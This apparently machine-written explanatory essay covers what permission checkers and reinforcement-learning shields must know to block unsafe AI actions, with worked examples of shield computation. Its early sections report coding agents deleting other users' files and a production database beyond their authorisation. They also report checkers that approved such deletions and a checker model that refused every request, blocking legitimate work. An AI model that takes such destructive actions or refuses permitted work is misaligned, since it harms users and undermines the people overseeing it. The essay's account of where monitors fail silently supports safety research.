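# What a Safety Mechanism Must Know About the World It Protects Against

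## Safety mechanisms and the kinds of knowledge they use

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or moving a robot arm, and using each result to choose the next action. A safety mechanism is anything engineers add to an agent or its surroundings to prevent harm, as distinct from the agent's own goal. Some mechanisms remove dangerous actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Others refer a question to a person, or send each proposed command to a second AI model for approval. All of them rely on information about the world, which can be missing, incomplete or false. Saying that a mechanism "knows" something means only that its designers built the information in, it receives the information as input, or it learned the information in training.

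### What would stop the wrong deletion

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a request to clean up old files from past experiments. The request gave a coding agent, a language model with access to a command line, a range of ticket numbers but didn't say whose files it could remove. The agent proposed deleting some that belonged to another user, and a permission checker, a second model that approves or blocks commands on the user's behalf, allowed it. When the researchers added an ownership restriction to the request, the checker blocked the same command. Checkers of this type already run by default in the agent Claude Code on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

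A guard that got this right the first time would need to know what the command does, including which files its pattern matches, who owns those files, and what the user permitted. It would also help to know whether anyone could undo the loss. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this last point with a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, two of which are rubbish. A third file, an old settings backup, looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents in the illustration deleted it, and a guard could not have told from the deletion command alone that no other copy existed.

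Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, take a similar list from a US government model of access control. To act safely, an agent needs to know at least the action, the object and the environment, and an instruction can be clear about any one of these while leaving the others open. They cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent reportedly working on a task meant for a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the real system, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups.

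### States, actions and rewards

Much of the research on safe agents describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, each a description of everything relevant at one moment, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Together they make up the dynamics, which describe how the world changes in response to the agent's actions. The agent receives numerical rewards as it acts and tries to maximize them over time. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

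A toy version of the cleanup has three states. In the starting state, the disk is full. In the good state, it has space and everybody's data is intact. In the bad state, it has space but a colleague's only copy of a dataset is gone. The agent can delete the old folder or archive it to another machine. Deleting always frees the space, but with probability 0.1 it destroys the only copy. Archiving never loses data and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the transfer times out and the agent has to try again. Freeing the disk earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9.

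Deleting is then worth 1. Archiving until it works is worth $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives about 0.98. Deleting is therefore the best policy under this reward, even though it destroys a colleague's data one time in ten, because the reward depends only on disk space.

A guard could prevent this at a loss of about 0.02 if it had three things. The first is knowledge of the dynamics, here the figure 0.1 or at least a bound on it, which the guard needs to distinguish deleting from archiving. The second is either a hazard label, which marks the bad state as harmful, or a specification, which states precisely what must never happen in a form that a program can check. Without one of these, the guard has no basis for blocking either action. The third is a safe fallback, an action assumed harmless that replaces the blocked one. Here the fallback is archiving, and without it the guard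 can only block, which leaves the disk full.

These numbers are rarely all known in real problems. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the robot's version of the problem with a system model, a cost function for the task and a set of safety constraints, any of which may be unknown or only partly known at the start. It also grades methods by how strongly they promise safety. The strongest ensure that the constraint always holds, others ensure that it holds with at least a stated probability, and the weakest only discourage violations with a penalty. At any level, a guarantee can come only from the assumptions made in setting up the problem.

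### Facts and norms

The figure 0.1 is a factual claim that enough observation of folders and backups would confirm or refute. The mark on the bad state is a norm, and watching the disk for a year would not show that a colleague's dataset matters more than free space.

Software engineers have had a notation for this split for decades. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates statements in the indicative mood, which describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does, from statements in the optative mood, which describe how people want it to be. If $E$ stands for the facts about the environment, $S$ for the specification of the machine and $R$ for the requirement, the engineer has to show that

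$$E, S \vdash R,$$

meaning that $R$ follows from $E$ and $S$ with no further knowledge of the environment. His example is a lift. The sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor at the sensor's signal therefore halts the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Now let the brake wear until the car coasts 14 inches. The controller still meets $S$ perfectly, and passengers step out of a car that stands almost six inches too high.

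*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) applies the same division to AI. A world model predicts what would happen if the system produced a given output, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The paper answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This is a fair reply, but writing beliefs down does not supply the ones that are missing.

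The artifact case involved both kinds of knowledge. Yang and colleagues distinguish target information, such as an artifact's owner, from authorization rules. Another person's ownership of the artifact is grounds for blocking only if the request limits the job to the user's own files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem with authorization. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the checker had correctly identified the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had typed as consent to that particular action.

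### The kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of dynamics is plainly factual, and so is what engineers can learn from a model's internals, meaning its written reasoning or its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes). These facts about the agent can reveal a harmful plan before any command runs, but internals are hard to interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and observe that checking compliance would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model.

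Hazard labels and specifications are norms about outcomes. Authorization scope, meaning which actions the user has permitted on which objects, is also a norm, but it depends on the user and the occasion. The same command can be routine for one developer and forbidden to another. Norms are also hard to write down. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language, and only about a quarter to a third of the translations kept the original meaning.

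People can supply either norms or facts. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only stops the robot's run when it becomes unsafe. The method uses these stops to build a warning system that flags a chosen fraction of future errors, and an alert can switch the robot into a backup mode. The person supplies the norm by judging what counts as unsafe, but the guarantee about the fraction flagged depends on the factual assumption that future runs resemble the ones the person judged.

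The safe fallback is easy to overlook because in many settings it seems to take no work to provide. In robotics it is a separate component. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a simple trusted controller overrides any unsafe action and keeps the system inside a safe region. Engineers can then verify the simple controller without verifying the complicated learned policy. The method learns the dynamics as it runs, but it still assumes that somebody has provided the backup controller and a region where that controller can keep the system. For a coding agent, the fallback is usually to do nothing. Doing nothing is harmless before a deletion, but it may cause harm halfway through a database migration, and it would make a drone in flight crash.

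### Two error rates and two toy guards

A guard can go wrong by letting through an action it should have stopped, or by stopping one it should have let through. The miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that get through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the guard stops. Yang and colleagues write $y_i = 1$ if action $i$ is out of scope and $\hat{y}_i = 1$ if the checker blocks it, with 0 otherwise, so that

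$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\sum_i y_i (1 - \hat{y}_i)}{\sum_i y_i}, \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \frac{\sum_i (1 - y_i)\, \hat{y}_i}{\sum_i (1 - y_i)}.$$

The miss rate and false-block rate are also called the false-negative and false-positive rates. Neither means much alone. A guard that blocks a random share $b$ of all actions has a miss rate of $1 - b$ and a false-block rate of $b$, which always add up to 1, so a guard does better than chance only when its two rates add up to clearly less than 1. The checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions (93%) and blocked 12 of 116 authorized ones (10%), about as well as if it had blocked one action in ten at random. The requests in that test were deliberately vague about scope, so the result reflects missing norms at least as much as poor reasoning.

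What a guard does when it lacks information can matter more than how sophisticated it is. For example, a guard might review 1,000 proposed deletions, 900 within the user's permission and 100 outside it, using a register of owners that covers 60% of the folders in each group. The guard decides correctly whenever the register has an entry. If it blocks every deletion without an entry, it stops all 100 forbidden deletions but also blocks 360 of the permitted ones. If it allows them instead, all 900 permitted deletions go through, along with 40 of the forbidden ones.

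Both guards use the same register. As the register's coverage shrinks to nothing, the cautious guard ends up blocking everything, which is safe but useless, while the permissive guard approves everything. Users complain within hours about the cautious guard's 360 wrongful blocks, but the permissive guard's 40 bad approvals look like all the others in its log. The permissive guard fails silently, meaning that it keeps running and reports no problem when its protection is gone.

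However, caution helps only when entries are missing from the register. If the register is complete but wrongly lists five of the other people's folders under the user's name, every folder has a listed owner, so the cautious guard approves those five deletions, just as the permissive one does.

Deployed systems contain both defaults, sometimes by accident. When Yang and colleagues put a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, into Claude Code's checker, the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second, more careful stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 because of the refusals, not better judgement. Wrongful blocks in a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

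*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the opposite default. Its verifier could reject an agent's proposal and ask for a revision, but after three attempts the system executed the last proposal anyway so that the episode could continue. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of tasks within the rules. The agents were small open models (9 and 20 billion parameters) that seldom recovered from a block. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code, a wrongful block usually leads to only a single retry. How much a block hinders an agent evidently depends on how well the agent can find another way to do the task.

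### Graceful degradation

Engineers say a system degrades gracefully when it gets worse in steps as conditions worsen. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) defines this precisely by giving a program a family of specifications. The program meets the preferred specification while conditions allow. If the environment forces it to fall back to a weaker one, it may behave in ways its designers do not want but have agreed in advance to tolerate.

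A system that meets its specification can still fail completely when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. The usual statement of correctness has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", which is true whenever the assumptions are false, whatever the system then does. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 planes arrive at once, a system that an algorithm built strictly to the formula may stop serving any of them. The researchers want a small violation of the assumptions to cause only a small violation of the guarantees.

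This idea needs adjusting for safety mechanisms, because even a "small" breach of the guarantee may mean a deleted database, so usefulness should be given up first. A safety mechanism degrades gracefully if, when knowledge is missing, it gradually loses usefulness or signals that the knowledge is missing, rather than silently losing safety. The test is to suppose that each piece of knowledge the mechanism relies on is absent, then partial, then wrong, and to check each time whether the mechanism loses safety, usefulness or the ability to warn that something has failed. The cautious guard passes this test when entries in its register are absent or partial but fails when they are wrong. The permissive guard fails in all three cases.

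Wrong knowledge is the hardest case because the mechanism has no missing information to detect. Engineers can sometimes quantify the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe with probability at least $(1 - \epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. But calculating the bound requires knowing $\epsilon$, and it doesn't show when the model has failed. To detect a failure, the mechanism needs a second source of information to compare with the first. A lift controller that measures where the car stopped will detect the worn brake on the next trip, while one that relies on the 8 inches will keep opening the doors.

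## A shield computed from a known model

In the toy cleanup, a guard given the odds, the bad state and a fallback could prevent the loss while giving up almost nothing. Shielding is a way to compute such a guard, called a shield, which stops the agent from choosing actions that would break a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns its policy by trial and error. The paper's shield works during training as well as afterwards, which matters when a single error could wreck the equipment.

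### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn how to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The researchers write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as $G$ ("at every step") and $X$ ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The limits on the level become $G(\text{level} > 0)$ and $G(\text{level} < 100)$. The wear rule for closing the valve is

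$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big),$$

which means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. A matching rule covers opening.

Any history that breaks one of these rules does so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. A program can therefore translate the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history step by step and enters an error state as soon as the history breaks a rule. For the wear rule, the automaton only has to track the valve's setting and how recently it changed.

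The shield must plan ahead to prevent violations, not just recognize them as they happen, so it also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of how the world can respond. In the tank's abstraction, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. It contains no probabilities and nothing about heating. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank might do, though it may include more.

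The algorithm pairs the states of the rule automaton with the states of the abstraction, giving 602 combined states for the tank, and treats the result as a game. The agent picks the actions, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst response that the abstraction allows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to solve such a game by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the error states and keeps adding states from which the opponent can force an error, until no more qualify. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if every possible response keeps the game inside that region.

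Simple arithmetic confirms the result for the tank. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since from 94 the level could reach 100. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

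### Independence from the learning agent

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check each action the agent chooses and replace the unsafe ones. In the second arrangement, the agent doesn't need any information about the shield, so engineers can add the shield after the agent is trained.

Neither arrangement depends on the agent's rewards, learning algorithm or network weights. The proof of safety covers every sequence of events that the world, the shield and any learner could produce. It holds even if the agent is trying to flood the room, as long as it can act only through the actions the shield controls. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It removes an action only if, in some world consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation that nothing afterwards could rule out.

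The researchers tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Each shield for the grid worlds and the car took two seconds or less to compute. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. On the tank, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. The lack of violations was expected, because the researchers had proved that it would hold in worlds that fit the abstraction. The experiments add evidence that a shield need not slow learning and often speeds it up.

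A shield has to stay in place after training, however, because the agent doesn't necessarily learn to act safely without it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. Shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments their final policies, run without the shield, were less safe than those of agents trained without one. This happened even when the shielded agents received a penalty for each blocked action.

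### A budget of risk

An absolute shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to disaster. If an agent must choose between a short route that is fatal with probability 0.10 and a long one that is fatal with probability 0.01, an absolute shield must block both. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead lets the designer set a permitted risk $p$, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching a bad state.

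Their method begins with the lowest probability of disaster that any policy could achieve from each state, $\beta^*(s)$. This equals 1 if $s$ is bad, and otherwise

$$\beta^*(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \beta^*(s').$$

The usual way to solve this equation starts from 0 in all the safe states and approaches the answer from below, so stopping early underestimates the danger. The researchers instead use algorithms that compute an upper bound $\beta$ at most a small $\epsilon$ above the true value.

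The shield then attaches a risk budget $b$ to the agent's current state, starting at $p$. At each step the agent chooses a probability $x(a)$ for each action and a budget $b'(s')$ for each state it might reach next. The shield accepts the choice if

$$\sum_a x(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b'(s') \le b \quad \text{and} \quad b'(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first condition prevents the budget from growing on average. The second ensures that the agent always has at least as much budget as the safest policy from its current state needs. A bad state has $\beta = 1$, so the agent's budget must be at least 1 when it reaches one. Since the average budget never exceeds $p$, the probability of having reached a bad state can't exceed $p$.

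With a permitted risk of 0.05, let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes the short route. If no danger remains after arrival, the agent can set the budget there to zero, and the shield requires

$$0.10q + 0.01(1 - q) \le 0.05,$$

which gives $q \le 4/9$. The agent may take the short route up to 44% of the time. The 5% is an average over this random choice, and on any trip where the choice falls on the short route, the risk is still 10%.

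The budget matters more when the trip has a second leg with the same two options. An agent that always takes the long route on the first leg uses 0.01 of its 0.05 budget and, if it survives, starts the second leg with $0.04/0.99$, or about 0.040. It may then take the short route with probability up to about 0.34. A shield that checked each leg separately against the 5% limit would allow the short route with probability 4/9 on both legs, for a total risk of $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05$, or almost 10%.

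This error occurs in published methods. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier design that limits the extra risk at each step without tracking the risks already taken. In one task, an agent managed a device's power supply with a permitted risk of 0.01. The step-by-step shield allowed every action, so the risk was 0.479, the same as without a shield. A shield that took the history into account held the risk to 0.010 and allowed 79% of the agent's actions.

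Heck and colleagues also prove that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are worlds where no shield of this kind can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that would take the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that would take it in both is not. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, the risk can exceed the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

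Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around this by making the agent divide its budget between the rooms before the coin lands. Their shield therefore requires more from the learner than the 2017 version did, and it can't be added unchanged to an arbitrary finished agent. In six simulated tasks, it kept the risk within the limit throughout training. It also earned more reward than two standard methods that learn from experience to respect a constraint, but the comparison is uneven because only the shield received the exact safety dynamics.

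### The knowledge behind the 4/9

The calculation needed the two risks, a label marking death as the bad outcome, a correct reading of the agent's position, and at least one option within the limit. Each of these can be hard to obtain outside a simulation.

The risks are the safety-relevant dynamics. An absolute shield can work with ranges, as in the tank example, but this probabilistic shield needs exact numbers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the assumption that these dynamics are known "strong" and note that most shielding methods share it. The assumption is easy to satisfy when the world is a program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that produces the model of a simulated grid world with a single function call, so the user never has to write or read it. No such function exists for a warehouse or a company's file server. Designers can at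 least leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In a version of *Pac-Man*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues dropped the coins from the safety model and kept only the positions and movements of the player and the ghost, which still left more than 100,000 states.

The labels were also easy to supply in these experiments, because the researchers had placed the bombs and lava themselves. If the model labels a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

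In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the images on the screen, while the shield received the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers from the simulator's internal state. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on its gauges. The review in *Communications of the ACM* likewise notes that a shield can keep a drone out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies shields for agents that see only part of the state. Such shields can remain safe by permitting fewer actions, but they still rely on a model of the environment.

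Finally, a safe action has to exist. If the permitted risk on the two routes were 0.005, even the long route would exceed it and there would be no shield to compute. The review recommends relaxing the requirement if possible. Könighofer and colleagues instead measure each action against the safest one available, so the shield always permits at least one. The agent can then always act, but its risk is no longer capped. If every available action has a 30% chance of disaster, the shield still permits at least one of them.

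### Can a shield do without a model?

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model, but argue that this is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state of the world, they write, "there is no way to know which actions are allowed" without some approximate model.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and built a shield that needs only access to the emulator, the program that runs the games. The shield tries out possible futures in the emulator for a limited number of steps and blocks actions that lead to violations. Nobody had to write an abstraction, because the emulator is a perfect model of the game. The example still supports the argument, since the shield relies on a working copy of the world instead of a written description.

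A better exception is a rule that doesn't depend on the state. In the toy cleanup, a guard could remove deletion from the agent's options and leave archiving, and it would need no figures about folders or backups. This works only when there is a harmless alternative. If a tank controller may never open its valve, for example, the tank will eventually run dry.

The argument therefore holds for actions that are safe in some states and dangerous in others, which include most useful actions. It doesn't show that somebody has to write the model down in advance, because knowledge about which actions are dangerous can also come from a person who stops the agent at the right moment or from records of past accidents.

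### When the abstraction is wrong

Suppose somebody fits a second tap to the tank, so that up to 2 litres per second can flow out. At 4 litres the shield still lets the agent close the valve, because in the abstraction the level can fall only to 1 litre before the valve may open again. The proof is still valid for a tank with one tap, but the real tank can now run out of water in two seconds.

The abstraction rules out some events, such as the level dropping from 4 litres to 2 in one second. Alshiekh and colleagues count every such event as a win for the shield, since it is only required to work in worlds that match the abstraction. In the game for the tank, all of these events lead to a single "paradise state" in which the shield has already won. Because no action can lose from there, the shield permits every action, and its protection ends at the first clear evidence that the model is wrong.

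The shield reaches the paradise state only when the abstraction is wrong, so reaching it could trigger a warning and a fallback, such as opening the valve and calling an engineer. This would alert people to a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. The design change is small, but it would catch only errors that show up in the observations before the harm occurs.

Errors in probabilities are harder to notice. If the short route is actually fatal with probability 0.20, an agent that takes it 4/9 of the time faces a risk of about 0.094 instead of 0.05. No single death contradicts the model, since it already predicts some deaths. Over 100 trips it predicts about 5, while the true average would be about 9, a difference that could easily be mistaken for bad luck. If the short route's real risk is only 0.02, the error puts nobody in extra danger, but the agent makes needless detours on more than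 half its trips.

Könighofer and colleagues observe that such errors can add up over time, which is one reason their shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead. But the shield can then miss a danger just beyond that limit, and the agent may reach a position where every option is risky.

Recent work on shielding treats the fixed model as a central weakness. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says a key limitation of existing methods is that they assume the abstraction is correct and never revise it. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write that the requirement to know the dynamics is "seldom met in practice", and that substituting estimates for the true probabilities can break the guarantee.

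## A shield when the model must be learned from samples

The shield in the two-route example used known risks of 0.10 and 0.01, but an engineer usually has only records of earlier trips. Suppose the records show ten trips on the short route and no accidents. Even when the true risk is 0.10, this happens with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The obvious estimate of the risk, accidents divided by trips, is then zero. A shield built on that estimate lets the agent take the short route every time, at twice the permitted risk of 0.05.

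In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published a robust shield that allows for this kind of luck. It replaces each estimated probability with an interval and protects against the worst value in that interval.

### A range for each probability

The method uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range built so that it contains the true probability with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. After $n$ trips without an accident, its upper end is the risk $u$ at which such a clean record would have a chance of only 2.5%:

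$$(1-u)^n = 0.025, \qquad u = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

After ten clean trips, $u$ is about 31%, so the robust shield blocks the short route. If the long route also has only ten clean trips, its upper bound is 31% too, and no shield can meet the 5% limit. Even a harmless route would need 72 clean trips before its upper bound fell below 5%.

Most problems involve many unknown probabilities, and those for the possible results of one action must add up to 1. The researchers therefore imagine an adversary who, after each action, picks the most harmful set of probabilities that the intervals allow. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the collection of sets open to the adversary, the lowest risk that the agent can be sure of from a state that is not already bad becomes

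$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \beta(s').$$

The rule for spending the risk budget changes in the same way, with the worst case in place of the known probabilities.

Suppose the records now cover 1,000 trips on each route, with 100 accidents on the short one and 10 on the long one. The upper bounds are about 12.0% and 1.8%, and the shield requires

$$0.120q + 0.018(1-q) \le 0.05,$$

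so the agent may take the short route about 31% of the time, compared with 44% when the risks are known. Its actual risk is then about 3.8%. The agent makes more detours than it needs to because the remaining uncertainty uses up part of its budget.

The guarantee involves two probabilities, the confidence in the intervals and the limit on risk. With 95% confidence, the intervals contain all the true values, and if they do, every policy the shield permits keeps the risk within the limit. If the sample happened to include so few bad outcomes that an interval misses the true value, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the shield's operation reveals this.

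All the intervals have to be right at once, so each must be wider when there are more of them. With 1,000 unknown probabilities and an overall confidence of 95%, the upper bound after ten clean trips rises from 31% to 65%. Modestly longer records make up for this, because the number of trips needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns.

### Results in simulated worlds

The researchers tested the shield on two versions of each of three simulated tasks: filling a data buffer for media streaming, crossing a grid with bombs, and playing *Pac-Man* with one ghost. For every pair of state and action, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator. They compared a shield that used the exact probabilities, one that used single best estimates of them, and two robust shields with an overall confidence of 95%. One robust shield received a list of the possible transitions,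 while the other had to learn these too.

With small and moderate samples, the shield that used single estimates often broke the safety threshold, although its agents tended to earn high rewards. The robust shields kept to the threshold throughout. They reduced the agent's reward when samples were few, but came close to the shield with exact probabilities as samples increased. In a version of *Pac-Man* where moves sometimes don't go as intended, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could be built.

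Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs. That is enough data to detect a shield that fails often, but not to confirm that a shield meets the 99% threshold used in one of the grid tasks. The main support for the robust shields is therefore the proof.

Being unable to build a shield is a useful failure because the engineer learns, before the agent acts, that there is too little data to support the promised guarantee. The engineer gets no such warning from a shield based on single estimates.

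The samples also came from a simulator, where accidents hurt nobody. Collecting 1,000 real trips on each route would mean about 110 accidents. However, a guarantee based on simulated trips covers the simulator, and it extends to the road only if the two agree. Records of normal operation avoid this possible mismatch but seldom include every action in every state. An action with no samples has a probability interval from 0 to 1, so the shield must treat it as something that could lead directly to disaster. A coding agent on a company's file server almost never meets the same state twice, so nearly all its actions would have no samples unless engineers could group similar states.

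*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that starts with no model and builds one from the agent's experience during training. By default, the shield permits actions the agent has never tried, since blocking them would stop the agent from learning. It can block an untried action if the model treats it as similar to one that ended badly. The shield significantly reduced the number of accidents in training, but it can't prevent an accident unlike any that has already happened.

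### What samples cannot rule out

After a million clean trips, the upper bound on the short route's risk is about 3.7 in a million. More clean trips keep lowering the bound, but it never reaches zero, because a small enough risk could always have gone unobserved. This hardly matters for a single trip, but the risk accumulates for an agent that must stay safe over many steps. If each step has a record of 1,000 clean samples, the adversary may still assign it a 0.37% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster is then about 52% over 200 steps, and it approaches certainty as the number of steps grows without limit.

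A shield for long tasks therefore needs a way to rule out transitions. One option is to supply the list of possible transitions, as the researchers did for one of their shields. The other is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. If the lower ends of the observed outcomes' probability intervals add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, any unseen outcome would have a probability below $p_{\min}$, so the shield can rule it out.

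With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, 368 trips without an accident are enough for the shield to declare an accident on a route impossible. If the true risk is 0.001 per trip, below the assumed minimum, there is a 69% chance that all 368 trips are accident-free and the shield treats the route as free of risk. An agent that then drives the route 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one accident, but the shield counts none of this risk against the agent's risk budget.

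The samples can't reveal this mistake, because $p_{\min}$ is an assumption about events too rare to appear in them. The designers of a simulated game can read the smallest probability from its code, but for a road or a file server, somebody has to choose a number, and that choice is hardest to defend for rare disasters.

### Filling the gaps between samples

Counting outcomes also fails for a robot or satellite whose state varies continuously, since no state recurs exactly. Shields for such systems often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an action from similar past measurements. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the data. This works only because the method assumes that the dynamics are smooth, so that similar states respond in similar ways.

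Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, combined a Gaussian process with a neural network to protect a simulated Earth-observing satellite. They collected 125,000 samples for each of its operating modes, divided its possible states into 51,450 regions, and calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of moving from one region to another. The shield had to keep the battery and the wheels that turn the satellite within their limits for the next two one-minute steps. When 1,000 satellites chose their actions at random for ten orbits, all those with the shield survived and all those without it failed.

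When the researchers required the satellite to stay safe forever, the algorithm found no safe action. They suspect that the satellite's description was too coarse, since it left out details such as which way the wheels were spinning. Their method also assumes a known limit on the size of random disturbances. If disturbances of any size were possible, however rare, the chance of staying inside a fixed region forever would be zero. The limit therefore serves the same purpose as $p_{\min}$ and is just as hard to confirm from data.

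A recovery shield needs less from its learned model because it predicts only a short way ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, the shield checks each proposed action by predicting the state after that action and after each of a fixed number of further steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with very high probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid stays within the safety limits and the last one fits inside the region where the backup controller can hold the system. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

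By the end of training, the method was perfectly safe on all ten simulated tasks. It violated the limits early in training, when the Gaussian processes had too little data to give accurate uncertainty estimates. The proof doesn't cover this period because it assumes those estimates are accurate.

The paper also shows that a weak backup controller can keep the agent from doing its task. On Hopper, a simulated robot that must hop forward without falling, the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot earned all 1,000 points available for staying upright and none for moving forward. The region in which the backup controller could provably keep the robot stable was too small to hop in. Better data about the dynamics would not by itself have fixed this.

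### Guarantees for the open world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to AI systems that deal with people, economies and ecosystems. Under their definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate rather than underestimate what could happen.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The lowest level has no explicit model, and the next is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Above these are causal models written with the help of machine learning, first those tested against scientists' own models and then those fully audited by experts. The next level is models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest level is a specification that holds in every possible world and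 so needs no model. One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

To account for people's behaviour, the paper suggests a version of the robust shield's adversary. The model includes a set of ways a person might behave, and the verifier checks that the system is safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but as with wide intervals, the more behaviour the set includes, the fewer actions pass the check.

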